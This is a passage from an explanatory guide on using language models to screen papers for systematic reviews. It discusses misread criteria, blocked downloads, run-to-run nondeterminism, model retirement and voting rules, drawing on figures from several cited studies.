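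They attribute GPT-4's mistakes to misread criteria. Three of the five involved a criterion that allowed either antipsychotics or mood stabilisers, both as the existing treatment and as the addition. GPT-4 rejected the trials because they did not mention an antipsychotic, as if the "or" had been an "and".

The contrast between the two models is based on ten papers and on explanations the models gave afterwards. It is also less clear than it appears from the labels, since GPT-4 rejected one trial because of the patients' alcohol dependence, a reason GPT-3.5 had also given.

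### Pages the model could not read

A model can also reject a relevant document because it never received the text. *Accelerating Discovery* (Matalonga, Amalfitano and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of how the aviation industry tests software that adapts to its surroundings. Much of the evidence is in company documents, so the researchers searched the web for PDFs and collected 8,482 links. A small language model running on their own computers judged each document against 13 rules and answered "yes", "no" or "doubt".

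Some websites blocked the download script and returned an error message or a check that the visitor was human, which the script saved as if it were the document. The model found nothing relevant in that text and often answered "no". A person who opened the same link could read the real document.

The team estimates that this affected about 10% of the links in a random sample of 368. The results for that sample also list 95 links (26%) as "not available", and the paper does not explain how the two figures relate. Most of the 95 probably failed to download at all. A person can at least see from the label that those links need another try, whereas an error page judged irrelevant looks like any other rejection.

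If 10% holds for the whole collection, the model rejected roughly 850 documents without receiving their content. When the researchers screened 1,506 search results by hand early in the project, they marked 60 (4%) for inclusion. At that rate, about 34 of the 850 would be relevant, which is substantial compared with the 224 documents that the model answered "yes" to. Losing them could also bias the review, because they come from companies whose websites block automated visitors.

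The reported 90% agreement with human researchers is the share of papers rejected by the researchers that the tool also rejected. A tool that rejected every paper would score 100%, so the figure does not show whether the tool rejects relevant papers. On a test set of 58 documents, the final prompt had the highest agreement on rejections but did not match the team on any document the team had marked "yes" or "doubt".

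### Criteria that shift during tuning

Matalonga and colleagues revised their prompt from November 2024 to February 2025, and their understanding of the criteria changed as they did so. Three researchers had first voted independently on the 58 test documents, with only moderate agreement. After several rounds of reading the model's answers, they voted again on nine of the documents, deliberately including some on which the model had given the same answer under different prompts. The voters were not told those answers, but they had already spent weeks working with the model's output. The new votes changed the reference standard, so the same version of the tool received a different score.

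Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's output. The practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted existing criteria to fit the output. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more output, they wanted to require this only of most names.

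Drift in how a team reads its criteria can be useful because it can expose vague wording. But if the team changes the prompt and the correct answers together, a rising score may mean either that the model is applying the criteria better or that the team has shifted its criteria towards the model's answers. To check which, the team can fix the criteria in writing, have people who have not seen the model's answers screen a new sample, and score the model on that sample. Any papers screened under the old reading need to be screened again.

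### Errors that recur and errors that vary

An error is systematic if it recurs each time the same model receives the same prompt and record, and random if it appears only on some runs. Repeating the prompt and taking the majority answer removes many random errors but no systematic ones.

Suppose that a model rejects a relevant paper with probability *p* on each run, independently of the other runs. The majority of three runs then rejects it with probability

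3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

Two models that each lose 20 of 100 relevant papers on a single run can lose different numbers when a majority of three runs decides. A model with a 20% chance of rejecting each paper, independently on each run, loses about 10, while a model that rejects the same 20 papers every time still loses 20.

Voting can make a wrong rejection more likely. When *p* is 0.8, the majority rejects the paper about 90% of the time, because voting favours the model's usual answer, whether or not that answer is right.

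Many of these errors are probably systematic. Matsui and colleagues set the temperature to zero and saw no variation when they repeated their tests, so a second run would have lost the same papers. In *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026), a model used hedging language on about 22% of the records in eight medical reviews, but it never changed a decision on a second pass, even when it received extra information from a separate classifier. A blocked web page will also produce the same wrong answer as long as the site blocks the script. Gemini's trouble with the negative criterion recurred, but Gemini made the right decision more often than not. If its answers vary on the same paper, repeating the screening should help.

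An error that is systematic in one model may be absent from another. GPT-4.1 mini did not have Gemini's problem with negation. In one review, Gemini treated almost any claim of relevance to industry as evidence that a study had taken place in industry. Keeping every paper that either model chose would have left 228 of 445, compared with the researcher's 33. The team added a third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and required all three to agree, which reduced the number to 43.

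Models can also reproduce the same misconception if it is common in their training text. Mäntylä and colleagues give the example of code review, in which programmers check each other's work. Researchers have found that it mostly catches problems that make code hard to maintain, but many people believe that it mainly catches faults in what a program does. Several models could therefore misjudge the same papers.

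### What clearer criteria and an "unclear" option can prevent

Clearer wording should help most where the team knows what it means but has not written it down. That could apply to 21 of the 45 rejections in the six reviews: the 12 over key terms, the 5 over how central a topic must be and the 4 over combined criteria. Mäntylä and colleagues advise teams to define each term, state what it includes and excludes, and list likely near misses. For example, a team could specify that any company that develops software belongs to the software industry.

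The logic of the instructions also needs care. Matalonga and colleagues' final prompt told the model to answer "no" if a document "does not satisfy any of the 13 rules", which could mean that the document fails all of the rules or only one. They had more success when they rewrote "reject" rules so that every rule was a condition for selection.

Careful wording does not prevent every error. When Huotala and colleagues rewrote criteria in the larger benchmark, the models still rejected most of the relevant papers. In one of the six reviews, the criteria explicitly distinguished using AI to test software from testing AI itself, yet both models kept several papers of the wrong kind.

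Better criteria also cannot supply a fact that the abstract omits, which was the problem in ten of the rejections. An "unclear" answer can help if it sends the paper to full-text screening. Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, told three models to assume that a criterion might be met when information was missing, and to reject a paper only if its abstract clearly contradicted a criterion. Across five medical reviews, recall was at least 90% for Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but between 77% and 89% for Qwen 2.5. They did not test the final prompt without this rule, so how much the rule contributed is unknown. In *Artificial Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o could answer "maybe", and the team kept those papers. GPT-4o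 found all 13 studies that the human reviewers finally selected, but it also included 96 papers unnecessarily.

The option to express doubt only helps if the model uses it. Matalonga and colleagues' model never answered "doubt" in the sample of 368 and did so only 13 times in the full collection. GPT-3.5 rejected two trials over an unstated detail despite the instruction to keep difficult cases. Huotala and colleagues report that in *Linguistic Polarity and Decision Architecture in Large Language Model–Based Abstract Screening*, Behrouzian, Meleti and colleagues (2026) got better results when models excluded papers outright than when they could label them "unsure". Mäntylä and colleagues suggest asking for a probability instead. Their models rarely answered 0.5 but fairly often gave 0.3 or 0.7, and people could check those papers first.

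None of this helps when a model misreads a source with high confidence, as it may have done with Volvo Trucks. The script should handle blocked web pages. It can check that it has retrieved a real document before prompting the model, and pass the link to a person if it has not.

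## Twelve models asked the same question five times

A team that screens the same records twice with the same model and prompt may select different papers each time. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two nominally identical runs of GPT-5.4 disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records. A team can control only some of the causes of this variation.

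### How a model picks its answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random, so a token with a probability of 40% comes up 40% of the time. Researchers call this sampling. The temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the choice favours the likeliest tokens. If *yᵢ* is the score of token *i*, its probability is

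e^(*yᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*yⱼ*/*T*).

Suppose a model rates a paper from 1 to 7, and at a temperature of 1 it gives "5" a probability of 50%, "4" 40% and "3" 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 60%, 38% and 2%. At 0.1, "5" has about 90% and "4" nearly all the rest. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the most likely token, "5".

Some services also let users set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, so outputs can still differ if the probabilities change between runs.

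Review teams often set the temperature to zero, but many newer models no longer allow it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the October 2026 version of its API, and requests that include it return an error. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, on OpenAI's forum, shows that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, generally do not accept the setting either. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any custom temperature. A team could therefore request zero, get randomly sampled answers and report the wrong setting.

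### Why answers change at temperature zero

Computers store the numbers in these calculations with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A large model performs billions of such operations for each token, and a different order can shift the final probabilities slightly.

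The shift can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware set-up, the same model gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word at temperature zero.

The order of the additions changes mainly because companies process many users' requests in batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the fastest way to split up the additions depends on the size of the batch, which rises and falls with traffic. The same record can therefore get a different answer depending on how many other people are using the service. The lab, an AI company, asked one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different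 texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used routines that add in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

Those routines are slower. In another of the lab's tests, they increased the time for a batch of requests from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server whose output fell by 56% when a single request needed such routines, and suggests this may be why companies mostly confine them to debugging and verification.

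Every screening prompt opens with the same instructions and criteria. Many servers save time by storing their calculations for a shared opening and reusing them, which also changes the order of additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this at temperature zero with one request at a time, so batches could not interfere. Without reuse, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. Reused and fresh calculations gave different outputs in 37% of tasks for one small model, and in 82% when the model's weights were compressed to four bits, as people often do to run a model on their own computer. Each task took about ten requests, so the rate for a single screening decision should be much lower.

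Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on multiple-choice tests at temperature zero and found that agreement between runs fell as answers got longer. Agreement also depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 99.6% of questions about whether a described path returns to its start, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions.

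A reasoning model writes a long text before giving even a one-digit verdict, so an early change can alter everything after it. Yuan and colleagues found that one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across hardware set-ups, although the contest has only 30 problems. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the numerical noise is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and largest between 0.2 and 0.8. In screening, decisions should therefore change mostly for papers on which the model is close to undecided.

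### A different model under the same name

A hosted model's answers can also change over time. Moving the model to other hardware can alter them even if the model stays the same, and users cannot see this. Sometimes the provider replaces the model but still accepts the old name. According to Google's API changelog, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October 2026. Google announced the change, but a script halfway through a set of records would have continued without an error, and a team that did not read the changelog would have screened the rest with a different model.

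Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. Google's "gemini-flash-latest" switched to a Gemini 3 model in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A name without "latest" in it can also be an alias. A reply in *Gemini 1.5 flash retirement date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, explains that "gemini-1.5-flash" pointed to whichever version was the latest.

A team has even less control when it uses a chat website such as ChatGPT. The site may choose between models and add instructions that the user cannot see. If a researcher pastes one abstract after another into the same conversation, the earlier abstracts and answers become part of the input, so the order of the records can affect the decisions. A script that sends each record as a separate request avoids this.

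### Five runs on two reviews

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) measured how much all this affects screening. They used the two software engineering reviews on which Felizardo and colleagues had tested GPT-4. One covers research combining human–computer interaction with AI, and the other the use of player types in educational games. After removing duplicates and records with missing or inconsistent details, they had 126 records (49 relevant) for the interaction review and 392 (127 relevant) for the games review.

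Hida and colleagues tested twelve models, three each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, between May and October 2025. Each review had two inclusion criteria. For the games review, a paper had to discuss the relationship between game elements and types of user, and how to use that relationship to analyse engagement. The researchers gave the model a paper's title, abstract and keywords, and asked it to rate how far it agreed that the paper met one criterion, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with no explanation. They used a separate prompt for the other criterion. A paper passed only if it scored at least 5 on both. They repeated the whole procedure five times at temperature zero.

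The table shows mean accuracy over the five runs for nine of the models, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The last row shows the score for excluding every paper.

| Model | Interaction review | Games review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.830 (0.027) | 0.831 (0.005) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.803 (0.004) | 0.678 (0.001) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.779 (0.007) | 0.835 (0.005) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.754 (0) | 0.668 (0) |
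| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.746 (0.022) | 0.780 (0.012) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.698 (0) | 0.835 (0.001) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.652 (0.036) | 0.370 (0.003) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.611 (0) | 0.807 (0.001) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.611 (0) | 0.676 (0) |
| *Excluding every paper* | *0.611* | *0.676* |

Results vary much less between runs than between models. On the interaction review, GPT-4o's standard deviation is about three papers out of 126, while the best and worst models are 22 percentage points apart. On the games review, the gap between models is 47 points. A model's ranking also depends on the review. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the weaker models on one and practically tied for first on the other.

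But accuracy understates how often decisions change. If a second run correctly keeps a paper that the first run wrongly excluded, but wrongly excludes another that the first run kept, two decisions have changed and accuracy is the same. Hida and colleagues therefore also compared the raw scores using Gwet's AC2, a version of the AC1 coefficient that gives partial credit for scores that are close but not identical. Agreement between runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0 for Llama 3.3 70B, and varied with the criterion and the review.

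Hida and colleagues used a version of AC2 that gives small differences little weight, so Gemini 2.5 Flash's value of 0.55 indicates less consistency than it appears to. A one-point difference counts only 1/36 as much as a six-point difference, the largest possible. If Gemini's scores had never differed by more than one point, the coefficient would have been at least about 0.87, so some scores must have differed by more. Gemini was the only one of the twelve models that reasons before answering by default, which may be why it was the least consistent, although Hida and colleagues did not test this.

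### How one point reverses a decision

The scores run from 1 to 7, but each paper must be either included or excluded. Suppose a paper scores 6 on one criterion in every run, and 5, 5, 4, 5 and 4 on the other. The rule includes it in three runs and excludes it in two. A paper that scores 6 or 7 on both criteria is included every time, and one that scores between 1 and 3 on both is excluded every time. Variation of this size therefore changes the decision only for papers near the cut-off, which are a minority.

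A borderline paper can fail on either criterion because it must score 5 on both. If it has an 80% chance of scoring 5 on each, and the two scores vary independently, it passes in only 64% of runs (0.8 × 0.8). Five runs would then produce conflicting decisions about it 89% of the time. A review with more criteria would exclude such papers even more often.

The cut-off also excludes papers that score 4, which the prompt defines as "neutral". A model that gives a 4 because the abstract does not settle the question drops a paper that many human screeners would keep until they had seen the full text. Lowering the cut-off to 4 would keep those papers but not remove the instability, because papers that move between 3 and 4 would become the borderline cases.

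A change from 5 to 4 barely lowers AC2, yet it can remove a paper from the review. A team can measure how stable its selection is by counting the papers whose final decision changed between runs.

### Stable and wrong

For four models, accuracy did not change across the five runs on the interaction review. Two of them, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.2 3B, classified 77 of the 126 papers correctly, an accuracy of 0.611. The original reviewers had excluded 77 papers, so rejecting every paper would give the same accuracy. Both models probably did reject every paper, including the 49 relevant ones. Llama 3.2 3B also had the accuracy that rejecting every paper would give in every run on the games review.

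Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answers in every run, but on the games review it classified three fewer papers correctly than excluding every paper would have. GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost as consistent on that review but much less accurate, misclassifying roughly 247 papers in each run. Only 127 papers were relevant, so at least 120 of those errors were irrelevant papers that it included.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the interaction review, but it varied more than any other model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. One standard deviation below its average score was still 0.803, well above all four models that did not vary, so a team that picked its screener by consistency would have chosen a less accurate one. Atil and colleagues found that models tended to be more consistent on multiple-choice tests where they were more accurate, but a consistent model may still be inaccurate on a particular review.

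Hida and colleagues recommend automating only the decisions on which all runs agree and sending the rest to a person. This would catch many of GPT-4o's borderline papers but none of the relevant papers that Llama 3.2 3B excluded, because that model's decisions were the same in every run. The researchers also advise teams to calculate the score for excluding every paper, which takes a minute and would have exposed the problem. Recall would expose it more directly, because it would be zero. Their main measure was accuracy, which they considered acceptable because relevant papers made up 39% of one set and 32% of the other. Even so, excluding every paper in the games review would give an accuracy of 0.676.

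### Missing abstracts and older classifiers

Hida and colleagues also tested which parts of a record the models need. They drew 50 papers at random from each review and ran four models on each sample with different combinations of title, abstract and keywords. Compared with using the abstract alone, adding the title, the keywords or both changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Replacing the abstract with the title and keywords lowered average accuracy by 5.55 points (95% interval 1.16 to 9.94).

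That is about three more wrong decisions in every 50 papers. Searches often return some records without abstracts. Hida and colleagues removed these before the main test, so the accuracies in the table apply only to records with abstracts. They advise against screening with a language model when most abstracts are missing.

Finally, they compared the language models with four older kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a support vector machine, naive Bayes and a random forest. These learn from labelled examples which words distinguish relevant papers. Each trained on 50 papers from a review and then classified the rest.

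On the interaction review, the better language models reached an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.82, and three of the older classifiers reached about 0.74. On the games review, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 score of 0.73, while logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 score of 0.68. F1 scores on the games review were much lower for the random forest (0.22) and naive Bayes (0.19). Llama 4 Scout, which was among the best on the interaction review, had the lowest F1 score on the games review, 0.04, because it excluded nearly every paper.

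The best language models did better than the older classifiers on both reviews, but the confidence intervals mostly overlapped, and Hida and colleagues conclude that the language models had no consistent advantage. With test sets of 76 and 342 papers, the overlap does not show that the methods are equally good. Language models also need no labelled examples. The older classifiers' decisions are easier to reproduce, because a team can save a trained classifier as a small file, publish it with the review and get the same decisions from it years later.

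### What a team can fix, and what it can only record

Most of the models in this experiment are already unavailable or soon will be. Anthropic retired the last of the three Claude models on 20 April 2026, before Hida and colleagues' preprint appeared on 1 May. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June and now limits Gemini 2.5 Flash to people who have used it before. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the last day for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. After that, a new team could rerun only the three Llama models, whose weights anyone can download.

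A model with downloadable weights is the best choice for a team that needs others to be able to repeat its screening. Atil and colleagues got identical results from Llama 3 8B when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations. The team should send one request at a time, turn off prefix caching (the reuse of computation for prompts that begin with the same text), and record the hardware and software versions. Yuan and colleagues also recommend calculating with 32-bit numbers, which removed nearly all the variation between their hardware set-ups.

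However, models small enough to run on a local computer may screen badly, as Llama 3.2 3B did. Training can help. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes a model with only 1.2 billion parameters that improved greatly after training on decisions from one review. But people have to make those decisions first, and the trained model is a screener for that review only.

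With a hosted model, a team can choose a dated version where the provider offers one. In Hida and colleagues' list, "claude-3-haiku-20240307" identifies a particular version, while "gpt-4o" does not. The team can also save the following:

- the full prompt, including the criteria as the model received them
- every setting, including the reasoning effort, and whether the service accepted it
- the date of each request and the model name that the service returned
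- the raw answer for every record in every run, along with the rule that turned answers into decisions

The raw answers are the most useful of these, because they can still be used when the model is no longer available. Another researcher can use them to apply a different cut-off, find the borderline papers and check any exclusion against its abstract.

Repeated runs show how much the answers vary, but five runs may underestimate the variation, as Hida and colleagues acknowledge. If a paper has a 5% chance of a different decision on each run, all five runs will agree 77% of the time. Runs on the same afternoon also miss any changes the provider makes later.

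A team cannot rerun a retired model, however well it documented the original screening. This matters when the team updates its review and has several hundred new papers to screen. If it uses a newer model for only the new papers, an apparent change in the research over time could come from the change of model. To avoid this, the team would have to rescreen the old records with the newer model.

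## Giving a model a vote beside people or other models

*The impact and applications of ChatGPT* (Gabashvili, 2023) reviewed existing reviews about ChatGPT in spring 2023. Gabashvili was the only author, so used ChatGPT as "another member of the team". Gabashvili screened the titles and the selected abstracts and full texts, and ChatGPT then screened the titles using the same criteria. When they disagreed, Gabashvili reviewed the record again, improved the prompt or checked the abstract until the two answers matched. Selection reduced the 142 potentially relevant reviews to 11.

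The paper does not report how often the two disagreed, how often Gabashvili's decision changed, or how many relevant reviews both might have missed. It lists the single author as a limitation but does not discuss ChatGPT's errors as a screener. Rewording the prompt until ChatGPT agrees also makes the final agreement hard to interpret, because the votes would match whether ChatGPT had corrected Gabashvili's mistakes or had come to repeat them. A file of the first-round votes would have helped readers tell which had happened.

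### The arithmetic of three votes

Suppose three voters each have a recall of 0.9 and miss relevant papers independently of one another. A union rule loses a relevant paper only if all three miss it, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001, so recall rises to 0.999. A unanimity rule keeps the paper only if all three vote to keep it, so recall falls to 0.9³ = 0.729. A majority rule keeps it if all three do (0.729) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243), so recall is 0.972.

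The same calculations work for irrelevant records. The table shows the results for a search that returns 100 relevant and 1,900 irrelevant records, if each voter wrongly keeps 15% of the irrelevant ones.

| Rule | Recall | Relevant lost | Irrelevant kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter | 0.900 | 10 | 285 |
| Union of three | 0.999 | 0.1 | 733 |
| Majority of three | 0.972 | 2.8 | 115 |
| Unanimity of three | 0.729 | 27.1 | 6 |

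The majority rule reduces both kinds of error here. But if the three voters always make mistakes on the same papers, every rule loses 10 relevant papers and keeps 285 irrelevant ones, as a single voter would.

Real voters fall in between. Suppose all three miss the same 5 papers and each misses another 5 independently. Union then loses 5 papers, about fifty times as many as under full independence, and the majority loses about 6. Some overlap is hard to avoid because all voters read the same abstracts, some of which omit the deciding fact, and models given the same prompt also share its ambiguous criteria.

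A majority vote among different voters, like one among repeated runs, helps only if each voter is right more often than not. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Huotala and colleagues use to argue that voting helps little when models are often wrong and mostly agree. The newer models in their benchmark sample missed 59% of the relevant papers on average. A majority vote of three independent models with that miss rate would do slightly worse, missing 63%.

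### How three doctors outvoted a good reader

Issaiy, Ghanaati and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological insights into ChatGPT's screening performance in systematic reviews*, compared all three voting rules on the same records. They made up six radiology topics, searched three databases and drew about 200 abstracts per topic, 1,198 in total. Three general physicians with over a year's experience in research synthesis screened the abstracts independently. Two more senior researchers set the reference standard, and a third decided the 55 records on which they disagreed. By that standard, 148 abstracts were relevant and 1,050 were not.

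GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the same abstracts from 1 to 5. For their main results, Issaiy and colleagues counted a rating of 3 or more as a vote to keep.

| Screener | Relevant kept | Relevant lost | Irrelevant kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 82 | 66 | 60 |
| Doctor 2 | 81 | 67 | 13 |
| Doctor 3 | 109 | 39 | 68 |
| Doctors, union | 133 | 15 | 119 |
| Doctors, majority | 92 | 56 | 19 |
| Doctors, unanimity | 47 | 101 | 3 |
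| ChatGPT, 3 or more | 140 | 8 | 366 |
| ChatGPT, 4 or more | 107 | 41 | 138 |

The majority kept 17 fewer relevant papers than Doctor 3 did alone, because it discarded every abstract that only one doctor voted for. There were 141 of these, and 41 were relevant. Discarding them would have spared the team 100 wasted readings but lost 41 relevant papers. At the default weight that Madeyski and colleagues suggest, ten wasted readings per lost paper, the loss outweighs the saving.

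The doctors' mistakes were not independent either. If they had been, we would expect all three doctors to miss the same relevant paper about 8 times, based on multiplying their miss rates, but this happened 15 times.

ChatGPT missed only 8 relevant papers, but most of its advantage comes from a lenient cut-off of 3. It kept 7 more relevant papers than the doctors' combined selections, which include every paper that at least one doctor kept, but it also kept 247 more irrelevant ones. That is about 35 extra irrelevant papers to read for each extra relevant one, and the difference in recall could be due to chance (p = 0.07). With the cut-off at 4, ChatGPT kept fewer relevant papers and more irrelevant ones than Doctor 3. Issaiy and colleagues also chose the cut-off of 3 using the same abstracts on which they report the results, which makes the model look slightly better than it is.

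They scored ChatGPT against the doctors and did not count it as a fourth voter, but the table can be used to estimate the result of keeping every paper that at least one of the four voted to include. This rule would have lost at most 8 relevant papers and kept between 366 and 485 irrelevant ones, which someone would then have had to remove by reading their full texts.

### Pairs of voters on 23 Cochrane reviews

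Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*. They reran the searches for all 23 reviews in one 2023 issue of Cochrane's database and got 119,695 records with abstracts. They counted the 271 papers that the reviews finally included as relevant. To try out prompts, they also built a set of 800 records from those 271 papers and 23 excluded papers from each review.

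They tested six models with several prompts, some of which pushed the model towards keeping papers. Three human researchers also screened the small set. The team then paired voters either "in parallel", where one vote was enough to keep a record (a union rule), or "in series", where both had to vote for it (unanimity).

On the small set, 66 parallel pairs kept every relevant paper, of which 60 were pairs of models and 6 paired a model with a person. That count overstates the number of ways to build a safe screening team, because each combination of model and prompt counts as a separate voter and the best pairs all included the same one. This voter, GPT-3.5 Turbo with a prompt that leaned heavily towards inclusion, had perfect recall and a precision of 0.458 by itself. The best pairs had the same precision, so its partners in them, including one person, improved neither recall nor precision.

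The paper's abstract reports that this best precision of 0.458 fell to 0.145 on the full search results, which is easy to misread. The 0.145 came from using Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in series, a pair that missed 84 of the 271 relevant papers. The pairs that still had perfect recall on the full results had a precision between 0.0036 and 0.0039.

Precision fell this far because relevant papers made up 34% of the small set but only 0.2% of the real search results. GPT-3.5 was at least as accurate on irrelevant records in the real search results as in the small set. The table shows the effect in numbers of records, calculated from the published rates.

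| Rule, on the full results | Relevant lost | Irrelevant kept (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 26 | 6,100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 48 | 2,150 |
| Either of these two | 17 | 6,500 |
| Both of these two | 57 | 1,700 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 0 | 69,400 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 69,400 |

Adding Claude to GPT-4o under the union rule recovered 9 papers but let in roughly 400 more irrelevant records, or about 50 per paper. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the review, but switching to GPT-3.5 to recover the last 17 papers would add far more, about 3,700 records per paper.

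The perfect recall is also weaker evidence than the size of the test suggests. The small set already contained all 271 relevant papers, and the team chose the GPT-3.5 prompt because it kept all of them. The full test added more than 100,000 irrelevant records but no new relevant papers.

GPT-4o and Claude missed 17 of the same papers. Based on these counts, they would have shared only about 5 misses if their mistakes were unrelated. In all six pairs without GPT-3.5, the models shared two to four times as many misses as expected if their mistakes were independent. Pairing a model with a person may not avoid this problem, since people and models tended to have low recall on the same reviews, although the link was fairly weak (R² = 0.20).

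### Three panels and the rules they used

Research teams describe their voting schemes with terms such as "consensus" and "two-reviewer procedure", which do not specify how a paper gets excluded. *Cutting Through the Clutter* (Joos, Keim and Fischer, 2024) combined several models by "consensus voting". *Exploring the Use of LLMs for the Selection Phase* (Thode, Iftikhar and Mendez, 2025) had two models imitate the usual pair of reviewers. *Accuracy of Large Language Models for Literature Screening in Thoracic Surgery* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a third model to settle disagreements between two others.

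| Panel | Voters | A paper is out if | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joos and colleagues | three or five models | every model rejects it | keeping |
| Thode and colleagues | two models | both reject it | keeping |
| Dai and colleagues, first test | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Gemini 1.5 Pro if they disagree | two of the three reject it | neither |
| Dai and colleagues, revised test | three repetitions with a looser prompt | every repetition rejects it | keeping |

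Joos and colleagues require a consensus to exclude a paper, which makes theirs a union rule: a paper stays in if any model votes to include it. They applied it to 8,323 papers from their own survey of network visualisation in virtual and augmented reality, 88 of them relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash missed 21 of the relevant papers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 and GPT-4o 8, but only one was missed by all three, and the human researchers had also found that paper doubtful. Together the three models kept 167 irrelevant papers. Adding two Llama models raised that number to 862 without recovering the missing paper.

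Joos, Keim and Fischer (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for Semi-Automatic Corpus Filtration in Systematic Literature Reviews*, repeated the test on the same papers with 13 newer models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B missed 8, 11 and 3 relevant papers when used alone. Together they missed none and kept 166 irrelevant papers. The result is excellent, but the researchers picked this trio from 286 possible trios after seeing the correct answers, which a team with a new topic would not have. Less selective groups also did well. The five commercial models together missed none and kept 183 irrelevant papers.

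Three models small enough to run on an ordinary computer, with about 8 billion parameters each, did worse. Individually, they missed 16, 8 and 32 relevant papers. All three missed the same 6 papers, when independent mistakes would have produced an average of about 0.5 such papers per review. Together, they also kept 426 irrelevant papers.

The original prompt told the models to discard a paper when they were unsure, so the union rule partly made up for strict instructions. Joos and colleagues also tried telling one of the small models, Llama 3.1 8B, to keep a paper when it was unsure, adding that it was only a first filter and that losing a relevant paper was the worse mistake. With this prompt, the model alone missed 6 relevant papers and kept 215 irrelevant ones, matching the recall of the three-model panel with half the reading. They wrote the new prompt after studying this model's mistakes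 on these papers, so it may do less well elsewhere, but a team should probably fix its prompt before adding more models.

Thode and colleagues tested five models on two published software engineering reviews. According to Huotala and colleagues, their two-model procedure kept a paper if either model did. Average recall was 99% and precision was 27%, compared with at most 98% and 27% for a single model. The second model would therefore save one of every 100 relevant papers. The procedure also leaves out the step in which human reviewers discuss disagreements and remove many of the irrelevant papers that only one of them kept.

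Mäntylä and colleagues call the higher recall from using several models artificial, while accepting that it can prevent losses. It is artificial because a union, which keeps every record that any voter includes, can never have lower recall than its best voter. Even a voter that tossed a coin for each record would be expected to recover half of the papers that the others missed and keep about half of the irrelevant records that they had excluded. Higher recall under a union rule is therefore no evidence that the extra model has any skill. The number of extra irrelevant records per recovered paper is a better test.

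### When a model breaks the tie

Dai and colleagues' procedure resembles human screening by two reviewers and an arbitrator, with GPT-4o and Claude as the reviewers and Gemini settling their disagreements. If Gemini assesses each disputed record independently, however, the outcome is the same as a majority vote of the three models. A relevant paper that GPT-4o and Claude both reject never reaches Gemini.

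The test used six published meta-analyses that compare removing part of a lung lobe with removing the whole lobe. For the reference standard, two people screened the same records by hand, and a third settled disagreements. On titles and abstracts, the models' pooled recall was 0.73 and their specificity was 0.99. Pooled recall was 0.87 when measured against the papers that people kept after reading the full text. The models kept 97 of the 113 papers that belonged in the meta-analyses.

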